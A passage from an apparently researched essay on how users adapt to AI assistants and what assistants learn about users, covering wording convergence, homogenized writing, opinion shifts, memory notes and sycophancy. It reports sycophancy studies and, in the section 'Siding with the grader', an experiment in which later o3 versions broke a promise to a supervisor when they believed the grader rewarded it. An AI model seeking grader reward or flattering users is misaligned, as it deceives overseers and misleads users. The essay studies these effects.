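| 0.15 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.27 | 3.68 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 3.22 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 2.44 | 0.89 |

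The paper states that users put in more effort as models improve, but its formula implies this only up to a quality of about 0.63, after which effort falls. Effort is low at both ends because a weak model isn't worth much trouble and a very good one works well without it. The switch from DALL-E 2 to DALL-E 3, which led people to write more, may have taken place in the range where effort still rises with quality.

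The formula also implies that skill matters less with better models. When capability is 0.3, a user with a skill of 1 gets a quality of 0.67 and a user with a skill of 0.5 gets 0.33. When capability is 0.9, they get 0.89 and 0.78. The experiment partly supported this, since people who performed poorly gained more from the upgrade.

Bigger tasks can cancel the saving in effort, as they did for the translator. Doubling the value of a good result from the model with a capability of 0.9 raises the best amount of effort from 2.44 to 3.21. Riedl and Weidmann also found signs that, contrary to the formula, skill with AI helps more on questions the AI is good at. The evidence for this is weak, and it compares different questions rather than older and newer models.

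Data from real users suggest that experience still helped in early 2026. *Learning curves*, Anthropic's Economic Index report for March (Anthropic, 2026), compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. Long-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and about 4 when the analysis also controlled for the model, purpose and country. Long-standing users were less likely to hand over a whole task with a single instruction and more likely to go back and forth with Claude.

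Early users may have learned how to get what they want, or they may have been different from the start. People who sign up early are often technical, and people who got poor results may have left before anyone counted them. Claude also judged which conversations had succeeded, so a conversation could count as a success if the user was happy with a wrong answer. A better study would follow the same people from their first week. It would also have to account for new models released in the meantime, since Jahani and colleagues note that prompts that work well with one version may do worse, or fail completely, with the next.

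Finding the right words seems the part of the user's work most likely to shrink, because a more capable model can understand a clumsy request. Someone still has to tell the model details it doesn't know, such as a particular person's dislike of golf jokes.

Failures could become harder to predict as models improve. In the survey by Vafa and colleagues, people changed their expectations more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, and a better model gives them fewer wrong answers to learn from. Someone who gives 50 tasks to a model that fails one time in ten will see about five failures, and may notice what they have in common. If the model fails one time in a hundred, she has about a 61% chance of seeing none, in which case she'll have little idea which kind of task to check.

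## When users adapt too much to a model

Someone who learns to give an assistant more detail has adapted to it, and usually gets better work in return. This is no more worrying than learning to use a sewing machine. The adaptation is excessive only if it costs her more than it gains her, by her own standards. That can happen in three ways:

- It takes more effort than it is worth.
- It changes what she says or wants in a way she would reject on reflection.
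- It fits a quirk that the next model won't have.

Adapting to a model's quirks saves time only while the model has those quirks. Suppose a user spends three hours finding phrases that stop a model from putting headings on everything, and the phrases save her two minutes per working day. She needs 90 working days to recover the three hours. If the developer replaces the model after 60, she has lost an hour.

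People also pick up words and ideas from whatever they read, without trying to suit the writer. A user who says "seat" because she doubts that a machine will understand "bench" is adapting to the machine. She might also say it only because she has just read the word, which could happen with a newspaper too. Picking up words and ideas this way can also leave her worse off by her own standards, but it needs a different remedy. If she trusts the machine to understand her, she has no reason to make allowances for it, but she can still pick things up from what it writes.

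### Copying a computer's words

*Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) reviews experiments that separate adapting to a partner from simply repeating a word one has read. In one of them, people took turns with an unseen partner to type the names of pictures. They twice named an object in their own way, for example as a "bench", and saw on the screen each time that the partner had understood. The partner then called it a "seat". People who thought the partner was a computer switched to its word 67% of the time, compared with 15% for people who thought it was a human. Both groups had read the same word from the same program, so the difference came from what they believed about the partner.

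In another experiment, everyone knew the partner was a computer. Some people saw a start-up screen that said "Basic version" with a copyright date of 1987, and others saw one that said "Advanced version" with a current date. The two versions behaved identically, but people copied the basic one more. *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2011) reports the same pattern from five experiments, using speech as well as text.

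Switching to "seat" took almost no effort but gained nothing, because "bench" had already worked twice. When people believed their partner was a non-native speaker of English, they stopped making extra allowances once they saw that he understood them, but they kept making them for a computer.

These people had good reason to expect little of a computer. Wu and Cai (2026), in *A model of rational interlocutors*, argue that the extra copying should weaken with language models, which few people regard as poor users of language. Data from real conversations support this. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much likelier one party was to use a word, or a type of word, just after the other had used it. The English results, in percentage points above the usual rate, were:

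| Who is responding | Common nouns | Function words, such as "the" and "not" |
|---|---|---|
| Users, to ChatGPT | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| People, to other people | 10.3 to 13.2 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| ChatGPT, to users | 44.2 | 6.8 |

Users matched ChatGPT's wording about as much as people match each other's, while ChatGPT matched its users' wording far more. ChatGPT also did this in the other seven languages Blevins studied. The matching in nouns partly reflects shared topics, since two parties discussing a story will both say "story", but function words depend much less on the topic. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old.

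In *Who Accommodates Whom?*, Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) found that users' pronoun use gradually became more like the model's in 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o. Blevins found no consistent trend within conversations, but used a different measure. Chen and colleagues also cite an earlier study of customer service conversations, in which people's first messages to a language model were 14.5% less polite and 5.3% less grammatically fluent than first messages to a human. These users had not yet read anything the model had written, so exposure to its text in that conversation can't explain the difference. Being less polite to the model probably did them no harm.

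### Words that outlast the conversation

Some words that chatbots overuse have also become more common in speech. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended to April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues searched 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation for words that ChatGPT overused. They estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT from the combined use of other words whose frequency had followed a similar course before its release. In science and technology podcasts, use of "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release (95% interval 22% to 63%).

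*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a smaller rise in such words in unscripted speech, and cautions that models may have only amplified existing trends. Yakura and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis as if ChatGPT had come out on earlier dates, and found no comparable rise. But podcasts don't show which speakers had used ChatGPT, and a speaker could have picked up "delve" from a colleague.

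Their experiment, with 496 people, tested the effect on individuals. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot secretly instructed to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures aloud for an imaginary future human partner. They used a word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it, and 23% of the time if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

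The chatbot was gone by then, so participants had no reason to adapt to it. The effect therefore came from exposure to it and lasted at least a few minutes. A comparison with a human partner would show whether the chatbot had any special influence, but Yakura and colleagues say the effect is similar in size to those found in studies of human dialogue.

Saying "mug" instead of "cup" harms nobody, but saying "delve" could make a speaker look like someone who lets a chatbot think for her, because the word became known as a sign of AI writing. Its use in science and technology podcasts later fell to about 15% below the level expected without ChatGPT, which suggests that some speakers rejected it on reflection. OpenAI's newer models had also largely dropped the word, so people who still said it no longer matched the models. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", remained more common than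 before.

### Writing that sounds less like its author

Writing assistants can change a text much more than this, because they supply whole phrases. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favorite food, celebrity and festival, and to email a boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some people in each group, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. When they wrote about a festival, the first suggestion was always Christmas.

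With suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 means identical. The accuracy of a program trained to tell the two groups apart fell from 90.6% to 83.5%, and on the emails alone it fell from 83% to 60%. Indian writing moved toward the Americans' unaided style more than American writing moved toward the Indians'. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain this, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. The statistical tests overstate the certainty of the rise in similarity, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent when the same few dozen people wrote them.

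The suggestions changed the essays but may not have changed how the participants write, since nobody tested how they wrote afterwards without suggestions. GPT-4o supplied about 53% of the text in the Indians' essays and 42% in the Americans', and essays with about half their text from the same model will naturally resemble each other. There are hints that the content shifted too. Three of the 36 Indians who saw suggestions chose sushi as their favorite food, and none of the 24 others did. But if three of the 60 were going to choose sushi anyway, all three would be in the group that saw suggestions about one time in five by chance.

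*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) comes closer to measuring a change in what people write themselves. When participants had an AI suggestion, their text became more like it in vocabulary, structure and sentiment, beyond what they copied word for word. A complete answer had a stronger effect than an outline.

Suggestions saved the Indian participants effort, cutting their average time per task from 278 seconds to 180. They had to accept more suggestions than the Americans for a similar saving, and edited them in slightly more of the tasks. Nobody asked them whether they would reject the result on reflection. One participant writing without suggestions described worshiping the goddess Lakshmi with her family at Diwali. Essays written with suggestions tended to mention lights, sweets and family gatherings, which is accurate but could describe many festivals.

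A harder case is a writer who adopts an assistant's phrasing and likes the result. Suppose she writes a charity's monthly newsletter, and after a year of using an assistant, her sentences are shorter and smoother and sound rather like everyone else's. She saves time, and she can keep this style even if the next model writes differently. Whether she has adapted too much therefore depends on whether she would still approve of the change on reflection.

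Her satisfaction is some evidence that she would, but she may not know what the assistant changed. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models revise student essays from 2021. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because their perks did not outweigh their cons. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model told to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason but kept her conclusion. The student might well have liked the smoother sentence until she noticed the reversal.

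Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who had it write much of their essay reported that the result was less creative and less in their own voice, but they were no less satisfied with it. They were also considerably more likely to stay neutral on the question. But people chose how much to use the model, and those without a strong opinion may have been more willing to let it write.

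People can evidently notice that they have lost some of their voice and not mind much, at least in a paid online study. They might mind more in personal writing, such as a wedding speech. For the newsletter, a fair check would be to show the writer her old and new versions side by side, point out any changes in meaning, and ask which she would rather send. If she still picks the new one, she has learned from the assistant as she might from a good editor.

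The assistant has shaped the taste she is judging with, but an editor or any author she reads closely would do the same. Her approval should count unless learning how she came by the taste would make her want to give it up. This test misses harm to readers, who may be worse off if thousands of charities send out newsletters that sound alike, even if every writer is content.

### Opinions that arrive as suggestions

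Writing with an assistant can also change a person's opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these people were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant. Their answers in a survey afterwards had also shifted.

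Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same kind of shift in two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, on topics including the death penalty and voting rights for felons. They published the results in March 2026 as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5.

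None of these people were trying to suit the model, so this is influence rather than adaptation. It seems to go beyond ordinary exposure to an argument, since Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that suggestions during writing moved opinions more than ready-made arguments did. The researchers attribute this to users persuading themselves by writing the biased view. But opinions also shifted among people who didn't accept the suggested text. They may have put the same point in their own words, or reading the suggestion may have been enough.

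*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people and records of 1,291 writing sessions. Reading the AI's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the work and left less room for coming up with ideas. The writers felt fully in control because they could always edit the text, but being able to reject any suggestion did not help them notice that the suggestions were setting the topics.

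The shift in opinion was arguably harmful because the assistant was deliberately one-sided and most users didn't realize it. Changing one's mind isn't harmful in itself, and someone who met a good new argument may be glad of it. Telling users about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. Either they stood by their new opinions or they couldn't undo the influence. A survey taken right after the task can't show which, or whether the new opinions lasted into the following week.

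### Requests that people stop making

The simplest way for users to adapt would be to stop asking for things the model will probably get wrong. This is also the hardest adaptation to find evidence for, because there is no record of requests that users never type.

Older voice assistants provide a precedent. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020) cites research in which people whose first attempts with Siri failed limited themselves to simple tasks they were sure it could handle. The evidence for language models is mostly isolated cases. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes one ChatGPT user who changed a request to something the model could do after it reported a limitation, and another who insisted that it could do what it had just declined to do. When a conversation stops, it's usually impossible to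 tell from the transcript whether the user was satisfied or gave up.

The interviews in *Feedback by Design* suggest that giving up on a chat is common among inexperienced users, some of whom didn't know they could tell the assistant what was wrong. Others corrected its output just enough to move on. But a user who abandons a chat may still pursue her goal by doing the task herself.

A better study would ask people each morning, before they opened an assistant, what they wanted to get done, and compare their answers with what they later requested. Researchers could then give the model the tasks people never requested, to distinguish sensible omissions, where the model fails, from over-adaptation, where it does well.

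This kind of mistake is more likely when models improve quickly, because a user who has stopped asking won't see the improvement. Suppose a task takes her an hour by hand, and trying it on a new model takes five minutes. If success would save the whole hour, it is worth trying when the chance of success is above one in 12. If she will do the task ten times, the threshold drops to one in 120. The people in Branigan and colleagues' experiments kept making allowances for a computer that had understood them every time. If users of current assistants are as slow to change their minds, many are probably not giving models tasks that would now be worth trying.

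Users' opinion of a model also depends on how it handles requests beyond its abilities. A user who gets a plain refusal at least learns where the limit is, or where the model puts it. *User Misconceptions* also found cases in which the model pretended to comply or steered the user toward a different task. A user who gets a fabricated result may conclude that she worded the request badly, and keep rewording a request the model can't fulfill.

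### Convergence between people, and what would show harm

People converge on each other's language too, and this often helps. *Mechanisms of alignment* argues that successful dialogue depends on speakers coming to share a picture of the situation they are discussing. Branigan and colleagues describe native English speakers who called a rocking chair "the chair that can go back and forth" when talking with a learner. The phrase was clumsy, but both sides understood it. A user who adopts an assistant's term for part of her spreadsheet may prevent confusion in the same way.

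However, people can use the same word without understanding it the same way. In a study of children that Branigan and colleagues also cite, partners both said "square" but meant different things by it. Similarly, a user who starts saying "refactor" because the assistant does may mean something different by it, and her fluent use of the word could hide the misunderstanding.

So convergence isn't a harm in itself, and on Blevins's figures users don't converge on ChatGPT much more than on a person. But a model talks to far more people than any person does. Two friends who pick up each other's expressions become more alike, while another pair picks up different ones. When millions of people talk to the same few models, they all move in the same direction, which Yakura and colleagues compare to the effect of early broadcasting. People may also absorb an AI system's errors more easily than a person's.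 *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* found that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves, and notes that AI judgments tend to be less noisy than human ones.

Evidence of harm would have to show that people change, that the change lasts, and that they wish it hadn't happened. The experiments on style and opinion tested people during a writing task or shortly after it. A stronger experiment would give a random half of a group of professional writers an assistant for three months, take it away, and test everyone a month later. A third group could work with a human editor for the same three months, to show whether the assistant has any effects that an editor doesn't.

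*The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes a measure that would suit this experiment. Researchers train a program to recognize each author from their original writing, then measure how many percentage points its accuracy drops on messages an assistant has rewritten. If the program identified who wrote 80% of the originals and 50% of the rewritten versions, the loss would be 30 points. The researchers could use the same measure on what the writers produce a month after losing the assistant, to see how much their own writing had changed. They would then have to show the writers their old and new work and ask whether they wanted their old style back.

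## What assistants learn about their users and their graders

Users wouldn't have to learn a model's quirks if the model learned about its users instead. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a design for machines that do this. In one example, a robot sees its owner looking for coffee every morning. The robot should try to get her what she wants, rather than start wanting coffee itself, and it should get better at helping her as it learns more about her.

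In what is now often called an assistance game, a person and a robot both act and receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the person wants, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each preference she might have and revises these probabilities as it watches her. Learning about her helps the robot earn more reward, so nobody needs to tell it to learn.

The person also does better if she knows how the robot will interpret her, even in a game that makes the robot responsible for understanding her. Suppose the two of them make office supplies, and she values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will infer that she strongly prefers them and make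 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore make one of each, which gives up 0.02 on her own turn to gain 4.1 on the robot's.

### Reading too much into a walk

The robot revises its probabilities with Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the chance of its observation if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

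Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use the example of a robot that watches a person to learn whether it may walk on the grass. Suppose it initially gives "allowed" and "forbidden" a 50% chance each. If the grass is forbidden, she will stay on the pavement. If it is allowed, she has no preference and will take the pavement half the time. The robot sees her on the pavement:

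P(forbidden | pavement) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

Now suppose she knows that the robot is learning from her and wants to teach it. If the grass were allowed, she would walk on it deliberately to show this. Her choice of the pavement is then conclusive:

P(forbidden | pavement) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The robot saw the same walk both times but drew different conclusions because it made different assumptions about why she took that path. If it mistakes an ordinary pedestrian for a teacher, it will become certain based on very little evidence. With the opposite mistake, it will learn less than it could have, but what it learns will be roughly right.

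An assistant faces a similar problem when a user leaves something out. Suppose someone asks for a hotel near a conference and doesn't mention price. The assistant will conclude that price doesn't matter to her if it assumes that she carefully states everything that does. If it assumes instead that she typed the first thing that came to mind, it will infer much less from the omission and might ask about price.

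Milli and Dragan proved that, in any game where both players share the reward, mistaking an ordinary person for a teacher never works out better than mistaking a teacher for an ordinary person. This follows because no robot does better with an ordinary person than one that treats her as ordinary, and a teacher, by definition, does at least as well with that robot as an ordinary person does.

Milli and Dragan also used data from an experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of which took away points. The experimenters told some of them that a learner would watch and then cross a different grid. Simulated robots then had to infer which colors were safe. Even with people who were trying to teach, a robot that treated everyone as an ordinary person did slightly better than one that assumed they were teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant.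 One reason is that only 70% of those asked to teach behaved more like the theory's teacher than like its ordinary person. Milli and Dragan estimate that this variation explains only part of the problem.

A robot that gets better at predicting behavior does not necessarily get better at inferring goals. To infer a goal, it needs accurate information about which actions are more common under one goal than under another. It can be badly wrong about how common an action is overall and still infer the goal well, or be right about that and infer the goal badly.

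### Approving of work one has misunderstood

People also teach machines by judging their work, and they can judge it wrongly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand and rewarded it for grasping a ball. Sometimes they rewarded the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp from the camera's position.

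Lang and Forré suggest attributing a person's approval to what she thought the machine did, rather than to what it did. If the machine knows that she thought it grasped something, it can learn that she likes grasping. They model her score as the sum of the features she notices, each multiplied by how much she values it.

In an example adapted from theirs, a reviewer scores three programs, giving each one 10 points if it works and taking off 20 if it has a security flaw.

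| Program | Works | Security flaw | Her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | None | 10 |
| B | Yes | Yes, and she notices it | −10 |
| C | Yes | Yes, but she misses it | 10 |

If the machine assumes that she noticed everything, it can't distinguish B from C, even though their scores differ by 20 points. Its best compromise is to estimate that a flaw lowers the score by 10 points, half the real figure. If it accounts for her missing the flaw in C, it can calculate the correct deduction from A and B. Without program B, even complete information about her beliefs wouldn't help, because none of her scores would depend on a flaw. A machine that assumed she had noticed everything would then infer that she doesn't mind flaws.

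This approach requires a good account of what the reviewer believes, and Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify those beliefs exactly. They propose using language models to build an approximate account, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

The machine in their proposal needs to know how its work looks to someone else, which is close to what psychologists call meta-accuracy in people. It can use this knowledge to ignore her approval of program C or to write more programs like C.

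### From a passing remark to a stored trait

Current assistants learn about a user from the conversation itself and from any saved notes, and users decide little of what goes into the notes. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 updates to ChatGPT's memory and found that the system had made more than 95% of them without the user directly asking.

Some of the notes concern users' thoughts and feelings. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives the example of a note that a user fears failure, especially when making major career decisions. The user could have said so outright, or the assistant could have inferred it from a bad day. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of companion and assistant programs, found that some store only what users said, while others also store what the system concluded about them. Users can't tell from a reply whether it relies on their own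 words or on the system's conclusions.

*Remembered as Brief*, a 2026 experiment, shows that a model can easily turn a user's passing comment into a trait. While chatting about something such as organizing a garage, a user made a passing remark on an unrelated theme, such as anxiety or numbers. Five models then wrote their own notes. The notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, compared with at most 5% without the remark.

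The researchers also checked whether a later answer left out information that the user needed for a decision. Four of the five models left it out more often after the earlier chat and its notes than with no earlier chat. But for Gemini, an earlier chat without the remark was enough to raise the rate from 16% to 27%. The remark itself made a clear difference, of 8 percentage points, only for DeepSeek.

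Assistants also comment on users' states of mind, with phrases such as "It sounds like you have a great plan". In the simulations by Yan and colleagues, such comments were about 8 points more frequent when the simulated user had a neurotic personality. So assistants respond to differences between users, but this doesn't show that they judge users' states of mind correctly.

An assistant could therefore know many facts about its user and still misunderstand her. A translator who once grumbled about a tax form may just have been tired. If her assistant assumes that figures bother her and leaves them out of its answers, she can't easily correct it, because she doesn't know what is missing.

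### Agreement that users haven't earned

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Because users are often right, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only inappropriate agreement, when a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or questioned. They sent 14 models messages designed to invite such agreement. Adding a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

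A model that knows more about its user may become more agreeable instead of more useful. But some of this effect had little to do with the particular user, since an earlier conversation with somebody else also made the models more agreeable. A long piece of impersonal analysis made them slightly less agreeable.

In Snodgrass's experiments, subordinates knew how their bosses saw them much better than they knew how the bosses saw themselves. A sycophantic model seems similar, in that training might make it good at predicting what earns approval but less good at identifying what the user needs.

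Approval shapes the model and seems to favor sycophancy to some extent. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews earlier work in which users who talked to agreeable models became more extreme and more certain in their attitudes. They also rated the agreeable answers as better and were more eager to use those models again.

However, much of the sycophancy in some models appears before anyone trains them on people's preferences. Between learning to predict text and training on preferences, a model usually learns to imitate example answers. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of small open models after each stage. These are the average scores for the three families, as percentages:

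| Test | After predicting text | After imitating examples | After preference training | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Spares the user's feelings when giving advice | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Scores on opinions and advice rose most when the models learned to imitate examples. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine combinations of test and family, by an average of 4.2 points. Some scores still rose later in training. The OLMo 3 family, for example, went from 82% to 94% on the opinion test during a last stage that mostly rewards answers a program can check.

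The largest of these models had 8 billion weights, and a commercial developer may do far more preference training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers also disagreed. One team found sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text, but another researcher couldn't find it in OpenAI's models at that stage. Someone also chose the example answers, perhaps partly because they were pleasant to read, so approval could have influenced that choice too. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy may have more to do with how developers choose their data than with users' preferences.

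How much approval favors agreeable answers also depends on who gives it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked at pairs of answers in three sets of human judgments. In a set from crowdworkers, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In a set from people in five countries, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The groups differed more when a user had made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favored the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the people in five countries slightly favored the less agreeable one.

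It is also unclear how much sycophantic models have learned about what pleases a particular user. A model that agrees with everybody needs to have learned only that people generally like agreement. This resembles stereotype accuracy, which explained much of the subordinates' success in Snodgrass's procedure. To test for relational accuracy, researchers could have a model predict the ratings that many users will give its answers, subtract the average rating for each answer, and check whether the predictions still match the users' ratings.

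The last part of the comparison, that these models don't know what users need, is the least convincing. Sycophancy shows that a model acts on what pleases people, but the model may still know what would help them. In research that *A Rational Analysis* cites, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Similarly, an employee who praises a plan he expects to fail may understand very well what his boss needs.

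If ignorance were the main cause, sycophancy should have declined as models became more capable. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no significant trend since 2024 in how one-sidedly models support a user's plans. All the models it tested, including several of the leading ones in September 2026, gave more reasons for the user's view than against it. Some of those users presumably had good plans, so one-sided support isn't a pure measure of sycophancy, but the results give no sign that greater capability reduces it.

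### Siding with the grader

During training, a model's grader has much more influence over it than any user will later. A model might therefore learn to work out what its grader rewards and do that, even when users or developers want something else. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a grader usually rewards what the developers want, and in those cases a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-meaning one.

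Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart by changing what a model believes. The team, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, made two copies of a model. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. If *R* is how often a copy uses the first style, the gap is

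*R*(grader likes it, users don't) − *R*(users like it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A negative gap means that it sides with users.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and (as a control) an invented EU law. When two of these other parties disagreed, the results changed much less during training.

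In another experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and finishing the task. The invented documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
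|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was very honest when it believed honesty would score well, and very dishonest when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

The trend was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main coding tests. The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained to please one party. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader or the leadership, but on three of four tests it suggested that the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this more to that model's training than to their method. If the method is biased toward the grader, it may exaggerate how much late versions of o3 favored the grader. The increase over time is harder to dismiss, because a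 constant bias would affect early and late versions alike.

These results fit the comparison with meta-accuracy better than sycophancy does. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, the late version recalled that the leadership would treat a broken commitment as a failure. It then wrote, "Would grader mark that as a pass?" and broke its promise. It acted on what it expected to score well, despite having recalled what its developers wanted. Unlike Snodgrass's subordinates, it was working from beliefs the researchers had planted, so the experiment shows how it used beliefs about its grader, not how accurate such beliefs normally are. The experiment also doesn't show how the released o3 treats its users.

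Users could still benefit from a reward-seeking model if its grader scored exactly what they needed. But a human grader may miss a security flaw, and an automated one may have poor instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with instructions that played these values down.

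### Models cast as bosses and subordinates

Even without a grader, a model could learn to defer to superiors by copying how people talk to their bosses. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) had six models play 14 pairs of roles, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous-chef, in conversations of up to 15 turns.

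Characters were more likely to give in to higher-ranking characters. When one GPT-5 character tried to persuade another, it succeeded 18.2% of the time if it ranked higher and 15.7% if it ranked lower. GPT-5 characters complied with 7.4% of improper requests, such as "Tell me a dirty joke", from superiors and 5.2% from subordinates. The other models showed differences in the same direction.

These gaps are small. Another GPT-5 model judged whether a character had complied or given in, and people agreed with its compliance verdicts in only about 80% of the cases they checked. The paper also reports two different compliance gaps for the same Llama model, 2.1 points in one table and 1.1 in another.

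The measure closest to interpretive labor was whether characters adapted their style to each other, for instance by using pronouns or articles about as often as people in the other's position. Subordinates adapted slightly more, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the two GPT models adapted little in either role. Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* reported that lower-ranking characters were more likely to adapt their language, but the study did not establish this.

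Vijjini told Science News that the models "are simply copying what's happening" in real conversations. His team's comparison of training stages is consistent with this, since preference training didn't significantly change the gaps in persuasion or compliance. The effect also seemed correctable. When the researchers described it to GPT-5 and told the model to avoid it, compliance fell to 0.3% for superiors and 0.2% for subordinates.

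So models can act out a hierarchy when someone gives them roles in one, but that doesn't show how an assistant treats its user. An actor playing a nervous clerk has to know how clerks behave around their bosses, but may not be nervous around the director. People can also defer without understanding, as Graeber found when he signed on the wrong line.

### When an assistant understands its user too well

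An assistant that models its user well may also be able to steer her, which is a serious objection to giving machines the job of understanding people. If the assistant knows she fears big career decisions, it can help her think calmly about a job offer, or use that fear to persuade her to turn it down.

In the assistance game, only the person knows her preferences at the start, and they never change. The machine shares her reward, so it gains nothing by misleading her about what she wants. But real users' opinions and tastes change, sometimes because of what an assistant writes. A machine rewarded for satisfying whatever preferences a user ended up with could do well by making her easier to satisfy. Somebody would have to decide whether her old or new preferences should count.

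Another reply is that an assistant can influence someone without understanding her. Each writing assistant in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues favored one side of an argument, regardless of who was writing, and still shifted people's opinions. Keeping an assistant ignorant of its users would therefore prevent only the kinds of influence that depend on knowing a person's weaknesses, though those kinds of influence may be the hardest for her to notice.

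Dorri and Zwick would limit what the system keeps, because forgetting makes it easier for people to forgive and to change. They suggest that companies delete old records by default, give users the same access to their records that the company has, and stop information from crossing between parts of a person's life, so that a remark to a health adviser does not turn up in a conversation about a loan.

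They don't test these measures, and access to the record would help only if it included the system's conclusions. A user who can read only what she typed won't find out that her assistant has labeled her anxious. Even a complete record wouldn't help much if she never looked at it, which is likely when the system writes most of the notes without being asked. If the assistant forgets what it recorded, she has to explain her situation again.

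Milli and Dragan suggest making people better teachers instead of making machines better at inferring what people mean. Simpler machines may be easier to teach, because people can predict how they will interpret an instruction. An assistant that took instructions literally would know less about its users that it could exploit, but they would have to spell out more of what they want. The student with the essay would have to ask for all her points every time, though she could count on getting them.

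## When an assistant should ask, and how often assistants do

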